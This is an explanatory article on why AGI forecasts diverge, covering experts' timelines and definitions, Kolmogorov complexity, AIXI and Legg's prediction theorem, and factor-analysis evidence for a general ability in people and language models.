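# How complex is intelligence? The disagreement and what it does to AGI forecasts

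## The question and the forecasts it divides

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can do. Researchers have no common test for it, and their forecasts for its arrival range from 2027 to the 2050s and beyond. Part of that spread comes from a disagreement about how complex intelligence is. Some researchers think general intelligence rests on a compact method of learning, which present systems either already have or are one idea away from having. Others think it is a large collection of separate abilities, each of which somebody has to work out. A third group thinks researchers already have most of the ideas and need more computation. These beliefs shape the forecasts, but a date also depends on how quickly researchers can supply the missing part and on what the forecaster counts as AGI.

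### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, if nobody slows the work down. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than people at almost everything and powerful enough to overthrow a government, according to Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for a different target, full automation.

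Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November, Inc. Russia reported. He raised it during a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Many of these results have not yet been independently checked. His earlier 50% estimate was for what he calls minimal AGI, and he was still "comfortable" with it in mid-September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026).

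Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, told the Wall Street Journal in October that he expects AGI within two to three years. Earlier in the year he had said three to five. In the profile, which Mint carried as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, his target is a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), expects superintelligence by 2030, by which he means AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* takes that wording from his essay.

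Other forecasts are later. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* in mid-2026 that AGI will not come this decade. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

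A forecast of this kind is called a timeline. It usually gives a probability for each year, but the public hears only one number. The median forecast is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Legg's 65% therefore puts his median before 2028. Christiano's one in three puts his median more than a year away, and he gives his warning because of how bad the outcome could be, not because he believes it will probably happen within the year.

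### What counts as AGI

Legg suggested putting the word "general" between "artificial" and "intelligence" for the title of an acquaintance's book about systems that do more than one thing well. In 2024 he defined AGI as a system with the kinds of mental ability that people have, and perhaps others (ITPro Today, *DeepMind Co-founder*, 2024). He has since distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole of human cognition, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. To test progress, he proposes that a system must first pass all the typical human tasks, and that teams of people with full access to its workings must then search for months without finding a weak point. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg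 sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something close to Legg's full AGI. At Davos in January 2026, in remarks that Marcus transcribes, he said he wanted a machine capable of what Einstein did with general relativity or Picasso with painting, and with physical skill as well. His proposed test is whether an AI could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905 using only what people knew by 1901, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). The two founders therefore agree less than their headlines suggest. If minimal AGI arrives around the start of 2028, Legg's interval between minimal and full AGI puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034, while Hassabis now expects his version in 2028 or 2029. Legg gave that interval before his November revision and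 may have shortened it since, but Hassabis still appears to expect a comparable level of AGI sooner.

Other definitions use different criteria. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the ability to do most economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors use a theory of human intelligence from psychology to divide cognition into ten domains, and test each one. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 57%, with a severe weakness in long-term memory. The researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns a new skill and disregards the skills it already has.

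Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorted such proposals by what each treats as the unit of achievement, then used each to judge the claim that today's systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the psychological test, Chollet's test and DeepMind's scale of levels, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that the systems replace labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may be out of date. The comparison still shows how executives at Nvidia and OpenAI could recently say that AGI is here, and Legg could call this premature, without disagreeing about what the models can do. Investors and regulators may also act on an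 announcement of AGI, and the companies that propose definitions have a financial stake in its timing.

Definitions do not explain the whole disagreement, though. Marcus says he shares Hassabis's definition, and in January they were also close on the date, because Hassabis then thought AGI was five to ten years away. By October the near end of Hassabis's range had moved about two years earlier and the far end about six, while Marcus's latest forecast was still "not this decade". Hassabis had changed his estimate of the remaining work. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of the change to progress with agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. It also reports that he admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, which is a reason not to treat his figures as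 exact.

### The systems behind the forecasts

Nearly everyone in this debate judges the distance to AGI from large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict text and then goes through further training to answer questions, reason and act. Training improves the network's output by gradually adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine that output. Compute is computing power, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For leading models, training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to figures collected by Sarma and colleagues.

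A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, the best models' scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. Human experts score around 90%. Researchers disagree about how much such a rise proves. Exam questions sometimes leak into the training data, and nobody knows how closely exam scores track the general ability that the forecasts are about.

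### Three questions inside one date

A forecaster who names a year for AGI has answered three questions, often without saying so: how much must still be discovered to get there from present systems, whether that work is one problem or several, and how fast people or machines can do it. Only the first two concern the complexity of intelligence.

Forecasters who agree on what AI still lacks can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they expect research to move at different speeds. In April 2026 Hassabis named several abilities that models still lack, among them learning continuously from experience, reliable memory and consistent reasoning. Suppose two forecasters agree at the end of 2026 that these three are the only gaps left. One expects human teams to need ten years for each gap and to close them in order, because each solution builds on the one before, so her date is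 2056. The other expects AI systems to do most of the research and close one gap a year, so his date is 2029, 27 years earlier. If the human teams could work on all three gaps at once, the first forecaster's date would be 2036, so it also matters whether the problems depend on one another.

Patel is a real example of this. He has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work, which is much of what the sceptics say. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI systems will take over the work of improving AI. His list of gaps probably differs from Marcus's, so the comparison between them is imperfect. But Patel's position is coherent, so believing that large pieces are missing does not by itself imply a late date.

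Believing that intelligence is simple doesn't imply that AGI will come soon either. Someone may think that intelligence comes down to one short idea and still expect a long wait, because nobody can say where to look for it. A field with enough people and money might close a dozen well-understood gaps sooner than it finds that one idea.

### Other causes of disagreement

Sarma and colleagues wrote their review for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. They had LLMs draft most of the text and checked it themselves, and the review is more useful as a summary of the positions than as evidence for any of them. They trace the disagreement to three "cruxes", questions whose answers change the forecast. The capability crux is whether more compute and data, with much the same designs, will produce AGI or whether AGI requires fundamentally new approaches. The diffusion crux is how quickly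 AGI would transform the economy once it existed. The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would keep improving after reaching human level at key tasks.

The question of complexity is mainly part of the capability crux. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence on it will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, especially from whether the resulting models can handle problems unlike any in their training. Higher benchmark scores alone would do little to settle the disagreement, because both camps expect them.

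Two forecasters who agree on every technical question can still differ over adoption. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity across whole sectors. Legg said in 2024 that practical deployment of AGI was "decades away", mentioning cost and the immaturity of robotics. At the same event, he stood by even odds of AGI by 2028. The two forecasts are consistent because the first is for widespread use and the second is for the first AGI system. However, software spreads faster than electric motors did, and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment, so the historical lag may be a poor guide.

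The forecasts also depend on chips and money. Most of those that Sarma and colleagues review assume that investment continues. If training compute keeps growing four- to sixfold a year, it will multiply by roughly 1,000 to 8,000 in five years. A chip shortage, tighter credit, a public backlash or new regulation could each stop that growth, even if nobody learned anything new about intelligence. Christiano explicitly makes his forecast conditional on nobody slowing down.

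The review then combines the cruxes into four typical positions:

| Position | Main assumption | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Present designs suffice with small improvements, and AI-run research speeds up progress | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling helps but needs some new designs | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning meets fundamental limits | 2050s or later |
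| Economic sceptic | Capability may come quickly, but barriers to deployment delay its effects | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

In the first three rows, the forecast date is later when more science is missing. That makes sense if human researchers do the work at their usual pace, but it doesn't fit Patel, who thinks that basic abilities are missing and still expects superintelligence by 2030. Sarma and colleagues describe a view that would undercut his forecast. Present architectures might be unable either to reach AGI or to invent the architectures that could. People would then have to make the conceptual leaps, and AI's missing abilities would limit how fast anyone could work out how to supply them.

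Positions on the capability crux also do not always match views on whether intelligence is simple or complex. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues that LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, a grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. He is therefore sceptical about scaling, but he proposes a single framework as the remedy, a network that learns abstract representations of the world by observing it, rather than a catalogue of separate faculties.

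## Four things "complex" can mean

LeCun proposes a single framework, which makes intelligence look simple. A network that followed it would still need heavy computation to train and would contain an enormous amount of knowledge, and nobody has yet reached human-level intelligence with this approach. One person could therefore call the system simple and another call it complex without disagreeing about any fact. Computer scientists already use the word loosely. Chen (2026) points out in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that the complexity of an algorithm means the time or memory it uses, while the complexity of a neural network usually means its number of layers.

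Arguments about AGI tend to run together four quantities:

- the description length of the learner, meaning the shortest complete statement of the procedure that learns;
- the description length of the learned content, meaning the knowledge and skills the learner ends up with;
- the computation needed to train the system or to run it;
- the effort needed to find the learner in the first place, in researchers' time, money and failed experiments.

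### Description length, exactly

The exact version of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. For a string of bits x, it is

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The program p is a string of bits, and l(p) is its length. U(p) = x means that U prints x when it runs p. So K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x.

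Legg and Marcus Hutter, who now also works at Google DeepMind, illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with a string of a trillion zeros. The string is long but has very low complexity, because a very short program can print zeros in a loop. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no such program, because there are too few short programs to cover all the possible strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 possible programs shorter than n bits. By the same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

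K depends on the choice of U, but only up to a constant. If a program q lets a second machine imitate the first, then switching to the second machine adds at most l(q) bits to the complexity of any string. No algorithm can compute K for every string, which is a harder problem. To show that a program is the shortest, one must rule out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones. In practice, the length of any program that prints x gives an upper bound on K(x).

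### A short training program and a gigabyte of weights

LLMs show how much simpler a learner can be than what it learns. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has published a series of minimal LLM programs. The smallest is 200 lines of Python and uses no outside libraries. It contains the neural network, the code that turns text into numbers, the method for adjusting the parameters and the loop that repeats the adjustment. In *microgpt*, Karpathy describes everything beyond those lines as "just efficiency".

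His larger program, nanochat, trains a small ChatGPT-style model and includes a web page for talking to it. It has about 8,000 lines, according to Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, or roughly 320 kilobytes at 40 characters a line. The model page for *nanochat* gives 560,988,160 parameters, or weights, for one published version, which loads with two bytes for each. The weights therefore take up about 1.12 gigabytes, some 3,500 times as much as the code. The 320 kilobytes understates what the program needs, because it relies on a large library, PyTorch. But the basic algorithm doesn't depend on PyTorch, since Karpathy's 200-line version runs without it.

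The extra material comes from the training text. Karpathy's smallest program also fixes the seed for its random choices, so every run gives identical results, as the explainer *How a GPT Works* notes. In such a program, the code, the text and the seed together determine every weight, so their combined length is an upper bound on the complexity of the weights, apart from a small constant. For most LLMs the training text is much bigger than the weights, so the size of the weights file is the tighter bound.

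So nanochat's complexity is either 320 kilobytes, for the learner, or up to 1.12 gigabytes, for the learned content. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter raise the same ambiguity when they ask whether a young child, who learns quickly, is as intelligent as an adult, who knows more. They choose the learner, and treat intelligence as the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

Which answer matters for a forecast depends on how the content gets into the system. Programmers writing 1.12 gigabytes by hand would have to produce the equivalent of 28 million lines, but training fills a file of that size within hours or days.

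None of this shows that the code for a *general* learner is short. The published nanochat model scored 32% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, and under 6% on a set of school mathematics problems. Leading models do far better, but they have more parameters, and their developers keep the training code private. Nobody knows how many more lines of code it would take to get from either nanochat or the leading models to AGI.

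### Computation can fall while the result stays the same

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 evaluations with three hours of training that cost about $73, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

Cheaper and faster chips account for some of the fall. But when Karpathy released nanochat in October 2025, it needed twelve hours on the same kind of eight-chip machine to slightly outperform GPT-2. If both comparisons used a similar measure, changes to the software cut the time about fourfold in three and a half months. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, attributes most such efficiency gains across the field to many small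 changes that add up.

Making a program efficient usually takes extra code. Another of Karpathy's programs, *nanoGPT*, has about 600 lines and takes four days on eight high-end chips to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2. His 200-line program could do the same in principle, but it handles numbers one at a time and would take far too long. The shortest description of a learner may therefore be a program that runs very slowly.

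### An ideal agent that nobody can run

Hutter's theory of universal AI is an extreme case. It describes the best possible learner in one line of mathematics, but no computer can run that learner.

The theory starts from an agent that takes actions in an environment, which returns observations and rewards. Almost any task fits. In a coin-guessing game, the guesses are the actions, the coins are the observations and the winnings are the rewards. The Legg–Hutter measure scores an agent across all such environments at once:

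Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The agent is a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. The cap keeps the sum finite, and it spares Legg and Hutter from having to choose how much future rewards should count.
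- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit description about one in a billion.

In this formula, K measures the complexity of the environments. The formula doesn't penalise or reward an agent for the length of its program.

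Legg and Hutter chose the weights to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a polynomial that fits those four numbers equally well gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by success across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights strongly affect the scores. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, scores very low because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher.

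AIXI is the agent that gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment μ as a hypothesis with a starting probability of 2^(−K(μ)), and updates these probabilities after every observation. It then works through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate rule for curiosity, because it explores when exploring is likely to lead to more reward later and stops once it is sure enough of its environment.

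Hutter concludes from this in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that he sees no reason in advance why ideal intelligent behaviour shouldn't have a simple description from which most traits of intelligence emerge. AIXI supports his claim about ideal behaviour. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI should be compared with the design and training code of an LLM rather than a trained LLM, because AIXI is a learning procedure and a trained LLM already contains learned content.

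But AIXI depends on K, which nobody can compute. Even if K were known, searching all possible futures would be infeasible. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need vastly more computing power for each small gain. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 possible programs of up to 100 bits, and 100 bits is about 12 characters of text. A machine that tested a billion billion programs per second would need about 80,000 years, and each extra bit would double that. The measure has the same problem, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

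Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which explains how engines work without specifying how to build one. They add that modern AI has mostly developed without this theory. Hutter's own *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* claims an elegant mathematical theory of AI, but only "some progress" towards an elegant computational one.

The one-line description also leaves out the choice of the machine U, so it can look shorter than it is if U contains some of the necessary assumptions. The choice adds only a constant to K, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that it can be disastrous for AIXI. With a badly chosen U, AIXI can start out almost certain that any departure from some arbitrary behaviour will end all future reward. It then never departs from that behaviour and never finds out that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter conclude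 that a Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective", because it depends on U. One could insist on a "natural" machine that other machines can imitate with a short program, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that somebody then has to choose those other machines.

### Legg's theorem

The ideal learner is short but impossible to run. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved a limit on how close to ideal a learner can be if it is both short and possible to run.

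He considered infinite sequences of bits that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next bit. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data. His theorem states that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity n or less must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof takes three steps:

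1. Take any predictor p and build a sequence to defeat it. At each position, run p to get its guess, then write down the opposite bit. The guess is wrong every time, so p never learns the sequence.
2. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions to flip each guess. So the sequence is at most a constant c bits more complex than p.
3. Suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less. It cannot learn the sequence from step 1, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. By step 2, the complexity of p must then be above n − c.

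Random guessing doesn't help, because each bit of the sequence can always be the one to which p assigns the lower probability. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. Most of its length encodes the number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing output forever. The predictor needs this number to determine when it can stop waiting for stuck programs, and it cannot infer the number from the sequence.

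Legg concluded that no elegant, highly general theory of prediction can also be a working algorithm. For real learners, this is weaker evidence that intelligence is complex than it sounds.

The theorem applies to the length of the predictor before it has seen any data. Suppose a sequence repeats the same random block of a million bits forever. Its complexity is about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn it after seeing the block repeat, and will then have the million bits in its memory. Legg's paper includes this kind of example, and LLM training is similar in that most of the final complexity comes from the data.

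The theorem also requires success on *every* sequence up to a given complexity. Legg himself showed that a single short predictor can learn any sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps. By the 300th bit, that allows more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could therefore generate, in practice, a sequence that only a complex predictor can learn.

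Nobody could run that short predictor either. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, which by the hundredth bit comes to about 6 × 10^60 steps for a single guess. If the predictor has to be fast, the same proof still applies. Generating the opposite of each guess takes hardly any longer than making the guess, so every short, fast learner will fail on some sequence that is also short to describe and fast to generate.

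This failure probably matters little for AGI. The sequence in the proof is built by running a copy of the learner and contradicting every guess it makes. Language, physics and office work aren't built that way. People can't predict every simple sequence either, and AGI only has to match people. A proof about all possible sequences can't settle how much a learner must have built into it to learn quickly in the real world. Legg did not take the theorem as a reason to expect a long wait for AGI.

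### Why a short idea can take long to find

A second theorem in Legg's paper is about finding these predictors. Once n passes a certain size, which he put at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of U and the axioms, no proof can show that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, even though such predictors exist. He inferred that work on very general prediction would have to become mainly experimental. AI research has in fact become mainly experimental, although real learners don't need so strong a guarantee.

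Mathematics offers a clear case of a short answer that took a long time to find. In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 as a prime number. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole proved him wrong by giving two factors:

2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

The proof fits on one line, and anyone can check it with a few minutes of multiplication. Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding it. A laptop can now find the factors in seconds by trying one divisor after another. The proof is as long as it was in 1903, but it takes less effort to find, because the effort to find something depends on who is searching and with what tools.

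Genewein and colleagues mention a more recent example, a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of speed-ups from quantum computing. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture, but they don't have to repeat the search for a proof.

Ideas about learning are harder to check than proofs. A researcher who has the right idea may see only a small improvement in a small experiment, and a proper test may need an expensive training run, so falling computation costs can reduce the effort of discovery. A researcher could now train GPT-2 nearly 600 times for what one training run cost in 2019.

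A program's length is also a poor guide to how long people took to work it out. Karpathy wrote his 200 lines after what he calls a "decade-long obsession" with simplifying LLMs, and they use methods that other researchers had already spent years developing.

Of the four quantities, only the computation and the effort of discovery affect a date directly. The two description lengths matter through them.

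| Sense of "complex" | If it is low | If it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Description length of the learner | There is little to build once someone has the idea, but the idea may take decades to find | Late if people must find many parts in order, earlier if they or AI systems can work on the parts at the same time |
| Description length of the learned content | Data is unlikely to cause a delay | Late if people must write the content by hand, with much less delay if the learner can take it from available data |
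| Computation to train or run the system | Early once the method exists, because present chips are enough | Later, at a date that depends on chips, spending and gains in efficiency |
| Effort to find the learner | Early, if the computation is affordable | Late at the usual human pace, earlier if AI systems take over much of the research |

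## One general ability or many separate ones

A learner made of many parts, each for its own kind of problem, will probably take longer to describe than one that uses the same method throughout. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an essay on an online forum, frames this contrast as two hypotheses. Under the compact hypothesis, a single method can efficiently solve most real-world problems. Under the ensemble hypothesis, a method that general is hopelessly slow or doesn't exist, and a general intelligence has to combine many narrow problem-solvers. The essay uses "compact" mostly to mean non-composite, which is not quite the same as short. It classes AIXI as non-compact despite its one-line definition, presumably because AIXI works by consulting every possible program.

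The best-known evidence for a single general ability comes from tests on people.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists have found the same pattern in many populations and with many sets of tests, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. They measure it with correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that there is no such tendency. Here is a small example with invented numbers:

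| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a way to check whether one hidden quantity could account for all six correlations. Suppose that a person's score on test i is

score = λᵢ × g + eᵢ

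where g is the person's level on the hidden factor, λᵢ (the test's "loading") is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and eᵢ is everything peculiar to the test, including luck. Put g and all the scores on a scale with a variance of 1. If the e terms have nothing to do with g or with one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The loadings then follow from the table:

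1. The square of the vocabulary loading is 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8.
2. Dividing the vocabulary correlations by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for pattern puzzles and 0.5 for digit recall.
3. Two correlations remain as a check. Arithmetic and digit recall should correlate at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and pattern puzzles and digit recall at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Both match.

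The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. The average over the four tests is 43.5%. Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most. It gives a higher figure for the same table, 57%, because the sum also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Even four unrelated tests would give 25% by this method.

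In real sets of human tests, the first principal component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. Psychologists call this general factor g. Versions of g extracted from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. g also predicts school results and job performance. Real tables are never as tidy as the invented one, because tests of similar content correlate more strongly than g alone would predict. The standard model since John Carroll's 1993 survey of the field therefore has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

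### Other ways to get the same table

Spearman suspected that g was a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without any general ability. He imagined the mind as a large number of small independent elements, which he called bonds, with each test drawing on some of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in any other. A test score is the sum of the person's strengths in the bonds the test uses. Vocabulary uses a random 640 bonds, arithmetic 490, pattern puzzles 360 and digit recall 250. Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 314 bonds by chance. Their correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of 640 × 490, or 314 ÷ 560 = 0.56. The same calculation for the other five pairs gives the rest of the table above. A factor analyst couldn't tell from the table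 alone whether it came from one ability or from a thousand.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, in 2006. They suggested that abilities start out independent and help one another grow, as a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. In a version with two abilities, each has its own natural limit, K₁ or K₂, and each gains a fraction m of the other's final level:

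x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

If the limits are independent and vary equally across people, the final levels correlate at 2m ÷ (1 + m²). With m = 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, even though there is no general ability at the start.

So g is a real statistical regularity, but it doesn't show how many mechanisms produce it. It is also limited in a more basic way as evidence about how complex intelligence is, because correlations across people reflect only how people differ. If everyone had the same hundred indispensable mental mechanisms and differed only in how fast their neurons fired, factor analysis would find one strong factor and no trace of the hundred mechanisms.

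The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who defends IQ tests as a measure of individual differences, makes a similar point in an essay in Aaronson's (2022) *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. He compares g to horsepower, a meaningful number that does not explain how cars move. In a follow-up in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he adds that decades ago a few lines of code could beat anyone at recalling digits or matching symbols, and old AI programs did well on several other parts of an IQ test. These programs had none of the general ability that accompanies such scores in people.

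### The general factor in language models

Researchers have run the same analysis on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive.

The first results conflicted. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one dominant factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence because it looked like acquired knowledge and they saw little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

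Later work mostly supports a single dominant factor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this number reproduces the scores on 39 benchmarks well. Epoch AI calls the largest remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. It also found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, against 0.79 within a category, so a model's score in one subject is nearly as informative about other subjects as about its own. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, and finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance. According to the paper, this may be evidence of a general capability, or it may mean that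 researchers keep writing essentially the same test.

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute asked whether the factor has changed over time. He collected the scores of 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, because developers had never reported the rest. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Among these models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

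That figure is well above the human 40–60%, but the two are hard to compare because Krakauer's models range from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to reasoning models from late 2024 and after. A test battery given to a group ranging from toddlers to graduates would also produce very high correlations, because the graduates would do better on every test. Krakauer therefore fitted a line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model fell above or below it. The first component's share of the variance dropped to 77%, but all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, so the general factor isn't just a by-product of newer models being better.

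He also compared models released close together. Among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance. Among seven from April to September 2024, it accounted for 77%. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, since laboratories had stopped building models the same way and begun to add tools, reasoning chains and extra training in code. For the newest models, the figure across four benchmarks was 64%, but this came from only four models.

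The evidence for such a fall is weak. Seven models is a small sample, and a fall could also result from scores nearing the maximum. By late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, and when scores bunch together, chance differences make up more of the remaining variance. Krakauer's own significance tests do not support a second factor in any group large enough to test.

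Krakauer's case for hidden trade-offs has a different problem. After he subtracts the common component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turn negative, and he concludes that models improve at some things partly at the expense of others. But his five benchmarks carry almost equal weight in the common component, so once that is subtracted, each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, and higher scores on some benchmarks must be offset by lower scores on others. Five quantities with that constraint and similar variances have an average correlation of −0.25 whatever the data, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pairings of MATH with GPQA Diamond and GSM8K with HumanEval may still be informative.

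### Shared ability or shared scale

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2026), proposes that the common factor comes from model size. Psychologists can leave size out of their equations because people don't differ tenfold in their number of neurons. Language models do differ that much in size, and bigger ones do better at nearly everything. Kearns fitted three kinds of statistical model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. In the one he proposes, size influences a set of capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared in this model, which also fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on held-out tasks better than the usual scaling methods.

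Shared data could have a similar effect. Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and use the same benchmarks to decide what to improve. Epoch AI also cautions that its own figures show higher correlations for benchmarks with sparse data over a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

If Kearns is right, the common factor gives little support to the compact hypothesis, because more parameters and data could improve a thousand separate mechanisms in a model together. But it still matters a lot for forecasts that one input raises so many scores. As long as that continues, nobody has to work through the skills one at a time.

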